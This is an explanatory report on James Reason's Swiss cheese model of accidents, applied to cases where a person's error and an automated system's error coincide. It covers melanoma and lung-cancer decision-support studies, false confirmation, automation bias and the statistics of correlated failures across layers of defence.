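# The Swiss Cheese Model of Accidents Applied to Human Mistakes and Automation Errors That Coincide

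## Reason's model: layers, holes, active failures and latent conditions

The Swiss cheese model is a way of explaining accidents in systems that have several safeguards, such as hospitals, airlines and nuclear power stations. The British psychologist James Reason developed it between the late 1980s and 2000. Each safeguard is a slice of Swiss cheese, each weakness in it is a hole, and people come to harm when the holes in successive slices line up. Some slices are people and some are machines. Their holes can line up when a person makes a mistake and the automated system that should have exposed it errs in a way that confirms, repeats or hides it.

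Surgery on the wrong side of the body is a simple case of an error that has to get past several checks. AHRQ's *Swiss Cheese Model*, a short entry by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes three of them. Radiology staff follow a convention for showing left and right on the films. The surgeon signs the correct site when first meeting the patient. In the operating room, staff review the medical record and check the signed site again. All three checks can fail when a patient arrives unconscious in an emergency. In the rush, a technologist may label the X-ray wrongly or hang it backwards, and the surgeon may not notice. The surgeon has never met the patient, so the site may be signed hastily or not at all. The last check depends on that signature, so it may fail too. In a planned operation, any one of these checks might have stopped the error.

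### The parts of the model

A hazard is something that can cause harm if nothing stops it, such as a high voltage, a poisonous gas or a drug that kills at ten times the usual dose. A defence, or layer, is anything meant to stop a hazard or catch an error. In *Human error*, the British Medical Journal (BMJ) article that made the model famous, Reason (2000) counted alarms, physical barriers and automatic shutdowns as layers, along with surgeons, pilots, control room operators, procedures and administrative controls. A colleague's second look and a computer's warning are therefore both layers in the model.

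A hole is a weakness in a layer that lets a hazard or an error through. Unlike the holes in real cheese, the holes in a defence open, close and move all the time. A pharmacist who checks prescriptions well in the morning may miss errors at the end of a double shift, and that hole closes after a night's sleep. When a ward silences a monitor because of repeated false alarms, the hole stays open until somebody turns the sound back on. A software update that fixes one fault and introduces another moves the hole.

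Reason attributed the holes to active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the patient or the system, and their effects are usually quick and short-lived. Latent conditions are weaknesses introduced earlier by designers, builders, managers or procedure writers. They can go unnoticed for years until they combine with other failures, and Reason compared them to "resident pathogens", germs that a body carries without falling ill. A latent condition can make errors more likely, as when understaffing leaves a nurse tired and rushed. It can also create a lasting hole in a defence, and the first example Reason lists is untrustworthy alarms and indicators. Even a good decision can create a latent condition. For example, a hospital may be right to buy a cheaper infusion pump so that it can pay for more nurses, even though the pump introduces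 a weakness.

Reason called the path through the layers a "trajectory of accident opportunity". It starts when a hazard meets a layer that has a hole in its path at that moment. The next layer usually stops the hazard, but if that layer also has a hole in the path, the hazard continues to the one after. It reaches a victim only if every layer lets it through. If a hole closes in time, the result is a near miss, and people learn from it only if someone reports it.

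Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, used the 1987 capsizing of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise off Zeebrugge as one of his cases. Several latent conditions existed before the ship left harbour: the crew was overworked and too small, management was pressing it to keep to a strict schedule for docking at Dover, and the docking facilities did not suit the ship. The local trigger was an unusually high tide, which, combined with the unsuitable facilities, left the ship nose-down in the water. The active failure was the crew's decision to sail with the bow doors open. Reason claimed that in disasters of this sort each cause is necessary and none is enough alone. If he was right, the ferry might have arrived safely in a normal tide, even with the same crew and the bow doors open.

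Such sequences often include an unsafe act at the front line, but Reason did not think one was essential. *Good and bad reasons*, Larouzee and Le Coze's 2020 history of the model, describes how he changed his diagram after reading accident reports such as the one on the space shuttle Challenger. He added a separate arrow from management decisions straight to the defences, because a catastrophe could happen without any active error.

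In the emergency operation, haste opened holes in several checks at once. AHRQ calls this a common failure mode and considers it distressingly frequent in health care, but gives no figures. The drawing can mislead here because scattered holes in separate slices make the failures look independent, and *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Perneger, 2005) describes the holes in the metaphor as opening and closing at random. The chance that two layers fail together needs its own calculation.

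### Slips, lapses and mistakes

Reason became interested in error one afternoon in the early 1970s, when he was making tea and his cat came to the kitchen door howling for food. He opened a tin and spooned cat food into the teapot. He did not think the error was random, because the two tasks were similar and he was doing them at the same time. According to Larouzee and Le Coze, he then began recording his daily errors and soon had his wife and his students doing the same.

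Reason defined an error as the failure of a planned series of actions or thoughts to reach its goal, when chance is not to blame. The cat food was a slip, because his plan to make tea was fine but he carried it out wrongly. A lapse is a failure of memory, such as pouring the water and forgetting the tea leaves. A mistake is a fault in the plan itself. A doctor who makes the wrong diagnosis and then prescribes the standard drug for it has made a mistake, however carefully she writes the prescription. The review *Current issues in patient safety in surgery* similarly separates a surgeon's choice of an inappropriate method from the poor execution of an appropriate one. Reason treated violations separately because they involve breaking a rule on purpose. People may do this out of habit or because equipment makes the rule hard to follow, but they rarely want to do harm. In everyday English, "mistake"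 covers most of these errors and violations, and that sense is fine where the type of error makes no difference.

The type of error affects whether the next check can catch it. Suppose a doctor means to order 5 milligrams of a drug and types 50. A program that compares orders with a table of maximum doses can catch this slip because the number is far outside the usual range. If the doctor instead misdiagnoses the patient, the order may be a normal dose of the usual drug for the wrong disease, and the program will let it through. Catching that mistake requires information that the doctor did not have or did not use.

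### The person approach and the system approach

Reason's BMJ article contrasted two approaches to error. People who take the person approach look for causes in the individual, such as forgetfulness, inattention, carelessness and poor motivation. Reason had little sympathy for their remedies, which also target the individual and include posters that appeal to fear, additional procedures, disciplinary measures, threats of litigation, retraining, and naming and shaming. People who take the system approach expect errors even in the best organisations. They look for causes in the workplace and in earlier decisions, and they try to change working conditions and build defences that can absorb an error.

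Reason recognised that the person approach survives because blaming somebody is emotionally satisfying, suits managers who want to keep the institution out of the matter, and, at least in Britain, was legally convenient. He objected to it on practical grounds. The best people sometimes make the worst errors, so removing a few bad ones will not help much. Mishaps also recur because the same circumstances provoke similar errors from different people. An organisation that punishes error will hear about fewer of its near misses, which it needs to find those circumstances. He compared dealing with active failures one at a time to swatting mosquitoes while leaving the swamp where they breed.

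His 1990 paper supports this view with figures from the US Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which had examined 180 reports of significant events from 1983 and 1984 and identified 387 root causes. The institute classed 52 per cent of them as human performance problems and 33 per cent as design problems. Reason concluded that operators had initiated only about 8 per cent of all the causes, and that most came from maintenance or from management decisions. The 8 per cent appears to be the share classed as "failure to follow procedures" (16 per cent of the 52). Lack of knowledge or training made up another 18 per cent of the human performance problems, which on this reading Reason attributed to the organisation. Attributing these to the operators instead would roughly double their share, to about 18 per cent of all causes. That is still a small share, but the difference shows how much such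 figures depend on who is held responsible for an untrained operator's mistakes. The figures also come from a single industry and cover events that were presumably, for the most part, far less serious than disasters.

People can also protect the system. Reason was particularly interested in "high reliability organisations", such as air traffic control centres and nuclear aircraft carriers, which do dangerous work with very few accidents. These organisations depend on people's ability to adapt, while managers elsewhere try to eliminate variation in what people do. Air traffic controllers, for example, can themselves form a layer of defence and disband it within minutes. Researchers saw them gather silently around a colleague who had too many aircraft on the screen, point at the dangerous spots and leave when the load eased.

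### From napkin to cheese

Reason's pathogen metaphor came from the two years he spent studying medicine before he turned to psychology. The layers came from John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer he met at a conference on human error in 1981. Nuclear engineers already used "defence in depth", the practice of placing several barriers between a reactor's dangers and the outside world. Reason recalled, in an account reproduced by Larouzee and Le Coze, that Wreathall drew a set of overlapping planes on a paper napkin in a pub in 1987, and that he himself added the holes.

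The 1990 paper and Reason's book *Human Error*, published the same year, presented the model to researchers. Its early planes stood for senior decision makers, line management, preconditions such as equipment and a trained workforce, productive activities, and defences, so only the last stood for defences. Reason first wrote of latent "failures", but later changed the word to "conditions" on Wreathall's advice, because a decision can create a weakness without being an error. His 1997 book for safety practitioners, *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*, reduced the model to hazards, defences and losses.

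Rob Lee, who headed Australia's Bureau of Air Safety Investigation, suggested the Swiss cheese image in the early 1990s. Reason used it in the BMJ in March 2000 because he was writing for doctors, who knew less about human error research than people in aviation or nuclear power did. The image was already popular among safety specialists. Perneger quotes the safety expert Ronald Westrum, who told a US advisory committee on blood safety in April 2000 about a conference at which six speakers in a row had shown Swiss cheese diagrams. Reason died on 4 February 2025, aged 86. *Hot cheese*, which proposes a replacement for Reason's model, acknowledges that critics have found the model too simple and too static. Use of Reason's model has kept growing despite this criticism.

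### HFACS, a checklist built on the model

Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann complained in 2000 that the Swiss cheese model does not tell accident investigators where to look. In response, they built the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), the best-known application of Reason's ideas. Delbarre explains in *Module 22 Facteurs humains et organisationnels*, a set of training slides for aircraft accident investigators, that investigators use HFACS to identify the active and latent failures behind an accident systematically and to decide where to direct training and prevention.

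*Safety* (Manno, 2014), an article by a US Air Force safety officer, names the system's four levels as organisational factors, unsafe supervision, preconditions and unsafe acts. In an invented example, a nurse on a night shift sets an infusion pump to ten times the intended rate, and the pump gives no warning. The unsafe act is the slip at the keypad. The preconditions include the nurse's fatigue and a display that is hard to read in the dark. Unsafe supervision is involved if a manager knew the shift was short-staffed and let it go ahead. The organisational factors might include a hiring freeze or the choice of that model of pump. The method is useful mainly because an investigator who works up the levels has to keep looking after finding the slip.

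The four levels come more from the planes of 1990 than from the slices of 2000. The two versions are easy to confuse, but the levels include events, such as unsafe acts, whereas the slices are barriers, such as alarms. *Understanding the "Swiss Cheese Model" and Its Application to Patient Safety* (Wiegmann, Wood and colleagues, 2022) joins the two by describing accidents as the breakdown or absence of safety barriers across the four levels. For an accident that involves a machine, the slices are more convenient because they give the pump's missing warning its own place. HFACS, a classification of human factors, has no separate level for the silent pump, so an investigator would probably enter it among the preconditions or trace it back to whoever chose or configured the pump.

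### Automation as a layer and as a source of hazard

In this report, automation means any machine or program that does, or advises on, work that a person would otherwise do. An autopilot holds an aircraft's course. An infusion pump delivers a drug at a set rate, a hospital program checks new prescriptions against a patient's allergies, and image software marks suspicious spots on a scan. A language model, a program that generates text in response to written requests, may draft a letter to a patient or check a doctor's draft for errors. These systems work in very different ways, but each can produce a wrong output, take a wrong action or fail to give a warning, even when every component works as its designers intended.

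Many automated systems are layers in Reason's sense, such as an allergy check that exists to catch a doctor's error. Others do the work itself and bring their own hazards. A pump that runs too fast can poison a patient even if the nurse makes no mistake. Very often the same machine does both. The pump delivers the drug and also sounds an alarm when the rate looks too high. A language model that checks one letter may write the next one and put a wrong dose in it. Reason noticed the same overlap among people. In a passage from his 1997 book that Larouzee and Le Coze quote, he remarked that it is often very hard to tell the productive parts of a system from the protective ones, and gave pilots and train drivers as examples.

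Machine errors also fit poorly into the division between active failures and latent conditions, because Reason reserved active failures for people. A machine's wrong output can cause harm as quickly as a person's slip, but its cause is usually a design, a setting or a body of data that somebody chose months or years earlier. In Reason's terms, that cause is a latent condition that a particular case has exposed.

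A new automated layer can also weaken the human layer. Reason described this in 1990, when the automation was mostly control room equipment. He wrote that cheap computing had supplied many of the new defences in high-risk industries but had also moved operators away from the processes they nominally governed. Much of the time they did little except watch for abnormal readings, and the system's elaborate defences had made it hard to understand. Counting slices would show the added layer but not the operator's reduced capability as a defence.

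### Two questions for each layer

Reason wrote that after an accident the important issue is "not who blundered, but how and why the defences failed". An investigator can therefore ask how and why each layer failed, whether it is a person, a procedure or a machine.

In the infusion pump case, the nurse's check failed because he glanced at the display and saw the number he expected. He was eleven hours into a shift, and no colleague was free to take a second look. The pump's upper rate limit was too high to stop the dose because staff had raised it some months earlier, after a run of false alarms that the ward had too few people to answer. Both faults stem from the same shortage of staff, but an investigator who asked only how the layers failed, and not why, would report the misread display and the badly chosen limit as unrelated. Reprimanding the nurse and replacing the pump would not fix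 the shortage.

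## False confirmation and the other ways a person and a machine can err together

The nurse in the infusion pump example set ten times the intended rate, and the pump gave no warning. If he knew that an alarm should sound at high rates, the silence gave him a reason to believe he had set the pump correctly. This is a false confirmation, in which the person and the machine are wrong in the same way and their agreement makes the mistake look verified.

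A person and a machine can also disagree, and either can be right. Suppose a doctor must decide whether a dark spot is a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. She makes up her mind and then sees a program's answer. "Confirmation" means that the program's answer matches hers, and "conflict" means that it differs. Either is "true" if the program's answer is right and "false" if it is wrong. In a true conflict, she has mistaken a melanoma for a mole and the program's answer is right, so the error remains only if she keeps her answer. In a false conflict, she has correctly recognised a mole and the program's answer is melanoma, so an error follows only if she changes hers. In a true confirmation, both are right, but occasionally the doctor then switches to the wrong answer anyway, which is called a "true confirmation error".

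Jussupow and colleagues drew the underlying two-by-two grid in 2021 and labelled its cells confirmation I and II and disconfirmation I and II. Rosenbacke replaced those labels with the more descriptive names in his doctoral thesis, *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025). Rosenbacke, Melhus and Stuckler had already described three errors (false confirmation, false conflict and true conflict) in a 2024 comment on a study of doctors diagnosing melanoma. Responding from the study's side in *Reply to* (2024), Wies, Hauser and Brinker accepted all three but objected that a list of errors alone is incomplete. They added the true confirmation error and the four outcomes in which the doctor ends up right, making eight in total.

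The four good outcomes matter because the names are used inconsistently. In one paper in his thesis, Rosenbacke defines a true conflict error as any case in which the physician is wrong and the AI is right. Elsewhere in the thesis, the definition also requires that the physician ignore the advice. Under the first definition, a mistake would still count as an error even if the physician corrected it because of the AI's answer. It is clearer to use "true conflict" for the situation and to call it an error only when the final answer is wrong.

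### The eight outcomes in a melanoma study

In the melanoma study, 109 physicians diagnosed the same lesions several times, at least two weeks apart and with different amounts of help. The table compares their unaided diagnoses with the ones they made after seeing an AI's answer and explanation. The counts come from Wies and colleagues, and the totals and percentages are calculated from those counts.

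| Situation | Doctor's first answer | AI's answer | Doctor kept first answer | Doctor changed it | Total | Wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True confirmation | right | right | 795 | 58 | 853 | 58 (7%) |
| False conflict | right | wrong | 82 | 64 | 146 | 64 (44%) |
| True conflict | wrong | right | 160 | 199 | 359 | 160 (45%) |
| False confirmation | wrong | wrong | 131 | 19 | 150 | 131 (87%) |

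Of the 1,508 diagnoses, 509 were wrong before the doctors saw the AI's answer and 413 were wrong afterwards, so the AI helped overall. It helped much less when it shared the doctor's mistake. Doctors who were wrong at first remained wrong in 160 of 359 cases (45 per cent) when the AI was right, compared with 131 of 150 (87 per cent) when the AI was also wrong. False confirmation arose in a tenth of the diagnoses but accounted for almost a third of the final errors.

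Doctors corrected more than half of their mistakes when the AI gave the right answer, but repeated 87 per cent of them when the AI had made the same mistake. The table cannot show whether the AI's agreement made doctors more likely to repeat their mistakes, because it has no comparison group of doctors who took a second look without any AI. Those doctors might also have repeated 87 per cent of their mistakes.

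The doctor sees only whether the AI's answer matches hers, so she cannot know which row of the table she is in. The answers matched in 1,003 decisions, and both were wrong in 150 of those (15 per cent). After a match, doctors kept their answer 92 per cent of the time. After a conflict, they changed it in 55 per cent of cases when the AI was right and 44 per cent when it was wrong, so they were only slightly better than chance at telling good advice from bad.

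The 58 true confirmation errors are harder to explain. Wies and colleagues suggest that unrealistic explanations may have put doctors off a correct answer. Or some doctors may simply have seen the lesion differently the second time, since weeks had passed between the two diagnoses. The same inconsistency could account for some of the 19 mistakes that doctors corrected even though the AI had repeated them, because there were only two possible answers and any change from the wrong one gave the right one.

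Both groups of authors agreed that the best clinicians lost accuracy. The 15 physicians who were more accurate than the AI made 26 mistakes in 205 decisions without it and 38 with it. Some of this decline is probably an artefact of how the group was chosen. Each physician made only about 14 decisions, and the unaided results probably determined who counted as "best". If so, some physicians got into the group by luck and would have done worse the next time even without the AI.

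They disagreed about the weakest clinicians. Rosenbacke and colleagues had written that AI "helped stamp out true conflict errors" in this group. Wies and colleagues replied that 52 of the group's 104 true conflicts still ended in error, slightly worse than the 45 per cent for all clinicians. Both sides have a point. The 20 weakest physicians corrected 52 mistakes in 272 decisions after the AI contradicted them, while the 15 best corrected 7 in 205. The weakest gained more because they had more mistakes to correct, not because they were readier to accept correction. The two groups hardly differed in false confirmations, where the weakest left 37 of 41 mistakes uncorrected and the best left 12 of 13. Thirteen cases are very few, but there is no sign in them that skill protects a doctor once she and the machine have made the same mistake.

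Distinguishing false confirmation from other shared errors requires a record of the doctor's first answer. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a pilot study of lung cancer detection on chest X-rays, shows the difficulty without one. Without AI, radiologists wrongly reported an abnormality in 51 per cent of readings of eight cancer-free cases. When the AI wrongly labelled those cases abnormal, the figure rose to between 80 and 86 per cent, depending on how the experimenters presented the AI's result. These figures suggest, roughly, that the AI confirmed an error the radiologist would have made anyway in about half the readings, and led the radiologist to abandon a correct answer in another third. But they are averages over eight cases, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the unaided figure runs from 19 to 82 per cent.

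### The same categories in lung cancer

*Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* (Prelaj, Miskovic and colleagues, 2026) applied the eight categories to a harder question. Immunotherapy, which helps the immune system attack a tumour, works for only some patients with advanced lung cancer. Twenty oncologists, ten of them lung cancer specialists, predicted from past patients' records whether the treatment had at least kept the cancer from progressing. Each oncologist assessed ten patients, and one specialist and one non-specialist assessed each patient, which gave 200 assessments of 100 patients. The oncologists then predicted again after seeing a statistical model's prediction and charts of the factors behind it.

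Their accuracy rose from 57 to 65 per cent. They adopted 74.5 per cent of the model's correct suggestions, but the specialists also adopted 72.2 per cent of its incorrect ones, and the non-specialists 63.6 per cent. If these rates refer to cases in which the model contradicted the doctor, as the wording suggests, the oncologists gave in to bad advice almost as often as to good advice, and considerably more often than the doctors in the melanoma study did. The gap between specialists and non-specialists could easily be due to chance in a study of this size, but it does not support the idea that expertise protects against a false conflict.

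The gain in accuracy is also less impressive than it looks. The treatment had controlled the cancer in 65 of the 100 patients, so an oncologist who predicted success for everybody would have been right 65 per cent of the time. The model mainly led the doctors to predict success more often. They recognised 87 per cent of the patients who benefited, up from 72 per cent, but the published figures imply that they recognised only about a quarter of those whose cancer progressed. Prelaj and colleagues consider the improvement among patients who benefited clinically valuable, and it may well be, since a doctor who wrongly expects failure might withhold a treatment that works. But most of the remaining errors were now predictions of success for patients who got worse.

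### "Both wrong" and "wrong in the same way"

The melanoma question and the lung cancer question each had two possible answers, so if the doctor and the machine were both wrong, they must have given the same answer. When there are more possible answers, they can give different wrong ones. Suppose a patient with chest pain has a blood clot in the lung. The doctor diagnoses heartburn, and the program's top suggestion is a strained muscle. Both are wrong, but the program's answer doesn't confirm the doctor's mistake, and the disagreement gives her a reason to examine the patient again.

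If a physician and an AI reach different wrong answers, a grid that records only whether each was right would put the case in the same cell as a false confirmation. Rosenbacke's definition avoids this by requiring the two to agree. That condition is essential because agreement makes the mistake look verified.

The number of possible answers affects how often two wrong parties agree. If a question has *k* possible answers and one is right, *k* − 1 are wrong. If both parties independently pick one of the wrong answers at random, the chance that they pick the same one is 1/(*k* − 1). That is a certainty with two possible answers, one in four with five, and one in ten with eleven.

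Real mistakes are less evenly spread, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose there are four wrong answers, and each party, when wrong, gives the most tempting one 70 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. When both are wrong, they agree with probability 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52, about twice as often as with an even spread. A long list of possible diagnoses therefore offers less protection when a rare disease looks like a common one.

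The eight-way table also doesn't work for questions with more than two possible answers, because a doctor who abandons a wrong answer may move to another wrong one. Prelaj and colleagues asked the oncologists to place each patient's survival in one of five bands, from under six months to at least 24 months, and the model supplied a curve of survival probability over time. The share of correct bands rose from 16.5 to 22.5 per cent, compared with the 20 per cent expected from picking a band at random. They scored these answers separately, with two points for the right band and one for a neighbouring band, and used the eight categories only for the yes-or-no question.

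When answers have an order, they can agree to different degrees. If the doctor expects a patient to live for 12 to 18 months, the model's curve points to about 20, and the patient dies after four, the two predictions fall in different bands but the doctor will hardly feel contradicted. A doctor who orders 50 milligrams of a drug and sees a suggested dose of 40 may just trim the order, when the right dose was 5. So the person and the machine err "in the same way" when the machine's wrong output is close enough to the person's that she sees no reason to reopen the question, even if the two are not identical.

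Doctors also give answers such as "maybe", which Rosenbacke admits his grid handles badly. Cut-offs create a similar difficulty. The lung cancer researchers converted their model's probabilities to yes or no at 0.5. For a doctor who expects the treatment to work, 0.51 would therefore count as a confirmation and 0.49 as a conflict, though the evidence is practically the same. Rosenbacke also points out that the truth in medicine is sometimes unknown, as when nobody can establish what a patient died of. In such cases, nobody can tell whether agreement between doctor and machine was a true or false confirmation.

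### Silent alarms, and who answers first

A silent alarm can reassure a person as much as a stated answer. A doctor who enters an order and sees no allergy warning may reasonably conclude that the program found no problem. But the silence reassures her only if she knows about the check and believes it is working. If the nurse had never heard of the pump's alarm, both layers would still have failed and the patient would have received the same overdose, but the nurse would not have taken the silence as confirmation that he was right. The two accidents look identical in Reason's model, but they need different remedies. A sign reading "alarm off" could have made the nurse who relied on the alarm check again, but it would have meant little to a nurse who had never heard of it.

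A program can also miss one problem while correctly marking another. For example, an X-ray might show an obvious fracture in the wrist and a faint one near the elbow. The doctor finds the wrist fracture, and the program marks only that one. Both findings are correct, but the doctor wrongly believes there is nothing more to find, and the program's single mark supports that belief. A researcher who scored only the reported fracture would classify the case as true confirmation.

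The order of events also matters, because an initial mistake is one that the person makes before taking the machine's answer into account. If the program's wrong mark is already on the scan when the doctor opens it, and she accepts it, the record will show two matching wrong answers, as it does after a false confirmation. But the program may have made the only initial mistake, which the doctor then adopted. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own search for evidence. Nobody can distinguish the two cases from the final record alone, so the melanoma and lung cancer researchers collected an unaided answer first, which many workplaces don't do.

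### Two holes in line, or one hole

In Reason's drawing, a false confirmation looks like two holes that happen to line up, one in the human slice and one in the machine's. Sometimes the errors do coincide by chance, as when a tired doctor misreads a mole and a program misjudges it because of a hair across the lens. If only one of them had erred, their disagreement would have exposed the mistake.

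At other times a single fault produces both errors. If a laboratory swaps two patients' samples, the doctor and the program can each interpret the result correctly and still reach the same wrong diagnosis. If a doctor types the wrong weight into the record, and both she and a dosing program calculate from it, their wrong answers will match. Drawing two holes for such an error is misleading, because neither the doctor nor the program checks the sample or the weight, so they act as one layer. The hole is shared if correcting one fault would have made both answers right.

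The infusion pump case falls between pure coincidence and a shared hole. The staff shortage led to both the nurse's misreading and the pump's inadequate limit, but by the night of the accident these were separate faults. Either a rested nurse or a proper limit would have been enough to catch the slip. The shortage made it more likely that both holes would be open at once.

The melanoma study is harder to classify. The doctors gave their first diagnosis without seeing the AI's, and Wies and colleagues infer that the two erred independently. The design rules out copying, but some melanomas may look so much like moles that they mislead doctors and programs alike. The counts could be used to test whether the two erred together more often than expected by chance. Nobody can correct a lesion's unusual appearance. Such a case is probably best described as two holes, one in each layer, that sit in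 the same place because the same appearance misleads both.

The lung cancer study shows that the two layers can share much of their information even when the person answers first. The model used nine routine items, such as blood values, smoking history and whether the cancer had spread to the bones, liver or brain. The oncologists had the same nine items and some further details. One of the most influential items was a score for how well the patient copes with daily life. A clinician assigns this score, and Prelaj and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on who assigns it. An overoptimistic score could therefore lead to errors by both the oncologist and the model.

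The oncologists also agreed with each other more when they used the model. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between specialists and non-specialists who assessed the same patient rose from 0.11 without the model to 0.48 with it. Their accuracy rose by only eight percentage points. If a hospital asks a second oncologist to check the first, the two would agree much more often once both use the model. Where the model is wrong, some of that agreement would come from both doctors accepting the same error, which puts the same hole in two layers of defense.

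## How often two layers fail on the same case

A second check can help only on cases the first check gets wrong. A hospital that wants to know how much a machine will help its doctors therefore needs the machine's error rate on the cases they get wrong, which may be much higher than its overall error rate.

The simplest estimate assumes that a program is just as likely to err on a case whether or not the doctor has erred on it. The two errors are then statistically independent, and the chance that both occur is the doctor's error rate multiplied by the program's. If a doctor misses one fracture in five and a program misses one in ten, both would miss the same fracture in one case out of fifty.

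### The argument for an imperfect extra layer

Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, used this multiplication rule to argue that an AI model working beside a person need not be safe on its own. The developers of LabSafety Bench, which tests whether models recognise dangers in scientific laboratories, had judged current models unsafe to deploy because none scored above 70 per cent at identifying hazards. If a researcher misses 20 per cent of hazards, an AI misses 30 per cent, and their errors are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, or 6 per cent. The gain is larger for a tired researcher on a night shift, whose misses the same AI would cut from 50 per cent to 15.

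Radpour is right that accuracy alone is a poor guide. A tool that finds some of the hazards a person misses is useful even if it misses many others, as long as the person acts on its warnings and keeps looking as carefully as before. But a person may look less carefully when using the tool. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) reported in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* that a tool for marking suspicious areas on breast X-rays reduced some readers' errors on some cases and increased some readers' errors on others.

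The figure of 6 per cent is less secure because it assumes that the researcher and the AI miss hazards independently. With accuracies of 80 and 70 per cent, the joint miss rate could be anywhere from 0 per cent, if the AI caught every hazard that the researcher missed, to 20 per cent, if it missed them all. Radpour assumed independence because a language model does not get tired, develop tunnel vision in an emergency or grow used to dangerous shortcuts. Radpour also accepts that correlated errors are the most dangerous kind, and gives the example of people who defer to a wrong answer. But errors can coincide even when the researcher and the AI assess hazards separately.

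Radpour cites a clinical study in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22 to 12 per cent. The combination evidently helped, but those two figures don't show whether human and AI errors were independent. If they were, and the AI alone had erred on 30 per cent of cases, for example, both would have erred on about 7 per cent.

The assumption that layers fail independently matters far more when there are more layers. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) considered ten safety techniques that each fail 10 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10 per cent of the time, so nine of the techniques add no protection.

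### What the covariance measures

The general formula adds one term to the multiplication rule:

P(both wrong) = P(person wrong) × P(machine wrong) + covariance

The first two terms are the error rates of the person and the machine when each works alone. Their product is how often both would err on the same case if their errors were independent. The covariance is the true joint error rate minus that product, so it is positive if the two err together more often than they would under independence, and negative if they do so less often. In Radpour's example, it can range from −6 to +14 percentage points.

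A correlation coefficient puts the covariance on a scale from −1 to 1, and for error rates even a small correlation can matter a lot. With a correlation of 0.2, which most people would call weak, the researcher and the AI would both miss almost 10 per cent of hazards instead of 6 per cent. The AI would still be worth having, since it would halve the researcher's misses, but anyone who had planned for 6 per cent would see over 50 per cent more accidents than expected.

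Covariance has two sources. To separate them, imagine that an experimenter shows a doctor the same mole a thousand times and erases her memory after each look. She errs 400 times. Each time, the experimenter also runs a program on the mole, and its answers vary a little from run to run. If the program errs more often when the doctor errs, then either one is influencing the other or something about the occasion, such as a smudged lens, is affecting both. If the program errs equally often whether the doctor is right or wrong, the two are *conditionally* independent, meaning that once we know which mole it is, knowing the doctor's answer doesn't help us predict the program's.

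The second source appears only when the experimenter moves on to other moles. The doctor may err on 40 per cent of looks at this mole and on 2 per cent at the next. If the program's chance of error rises and falls in the same way, the two will err together more often than the product of their overall rates, even though neither influences the other on any single mole. The full covariance is the sum of two parts:

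covariance = average covariance within a case + covariance of the two chances of error across cases

Keeping the doctor and the program apart removes influence from the first part. It leaves the second untouched.

### Why hard cases make errors coincide

Some railway and aircraft systems run two or more programs that separate teams have written for the same job, in the hope that the programs will not fail together. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, criticize engineers for using the word "independent" too freely. Two teams that never speak to each other have worked independently in the everyday sense, but their programs may still fail on the same inputs.

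In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently, running a million tests on each of 27 versions. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) reports that the versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Eckhardt and Lee had published an explanation the year before. In their model, every input has a difficulty, the chance that a program from a randomly chosen team will fail on it. If two teams work separately, the chance that both programs fail on a given input is its difficulty squared. The joint failure rate is the average of these squares, which exceeds the square of the average difficulty by the variance of the difficulty. That variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so only then do two separately written programs fail independently.

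The same arithmetic applies to a person and a machine. Suppose 90 per cent of cases are easy and 10 per cent are hard, and the person and the machine each err on 5 per cent of the easy cases and half of the hard ones. Each works without access to the other's answer.

| Kind of case | Share of all cases | Person errs | Machine errs | Both err |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 5% | 5% | 0.25% |
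| Hard | 10% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| All cases | 100% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 2.7% |

Suppose a person and an automated system each err on 5 per cent of cases in a group that makes up 90 per cent of the total, and on 50 per cent of the remaining cases, with independent errors within each group. Each then errs on 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 50 = 9.5 per cent of all cases. Multiplying the two overall rates gives a joint error rate of 0.9 per cent, but the true rate is 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 25 = 2.7 per cent, three times as high. The difference of 1.8 percentage points is the covariance, and the correlation is only 0.21.

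The machine errs on 9.5 per cent of all cases but on 29 per cent of the cases the doctor gets wrong, so a buyer who knew only the overall rate might overestimate how often it would be right when the doctor was wrong. The rate is higher because more than half of the doctor's mistakes are on hard cases, where the machine is wrong about half the time. Over nine-tenths of the joint errors are on those hard cases, so a trial that used mostly easy ones would barely detect the problem.

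Circumstances can also make a case difficult. In the infusion pump example, a night on the short-staffed ward is a "hard case" for both the nurse and the pump, whatever drug the nurse is giving.

### When the machine finds different cases hard

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that a given input was equally hard for all the programs. Littlewood and Miller dropped this assumption in 1989, so that an input could be hard for programs written by one method and easy for programs written by another. The variance in the formula then becomes a covariance between two sets of difficulties, which can be negative. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains that a pair of programs can therefore be more reliable than independence would predict, and that the Eckhardt and Lee result is the worst case.

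*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) applies this reasoning to a specialist who checks mammograms (breast X-rays) for cancer and a tool that marks suspicious features on them. In the intended procedure, the specialist examines the films alone, then looks at the tool's marks and reconsiders. A cancer escapes detection at this stage only if both the specialist and the tool overlook it. The probability of this is the product of their miss rates plus the covariance between those rates across cases. Strigini and colleagues pointed out that examining the films separately makes the two sets of errors independent only conditionally, given the film, because the same film may be difficult for both.

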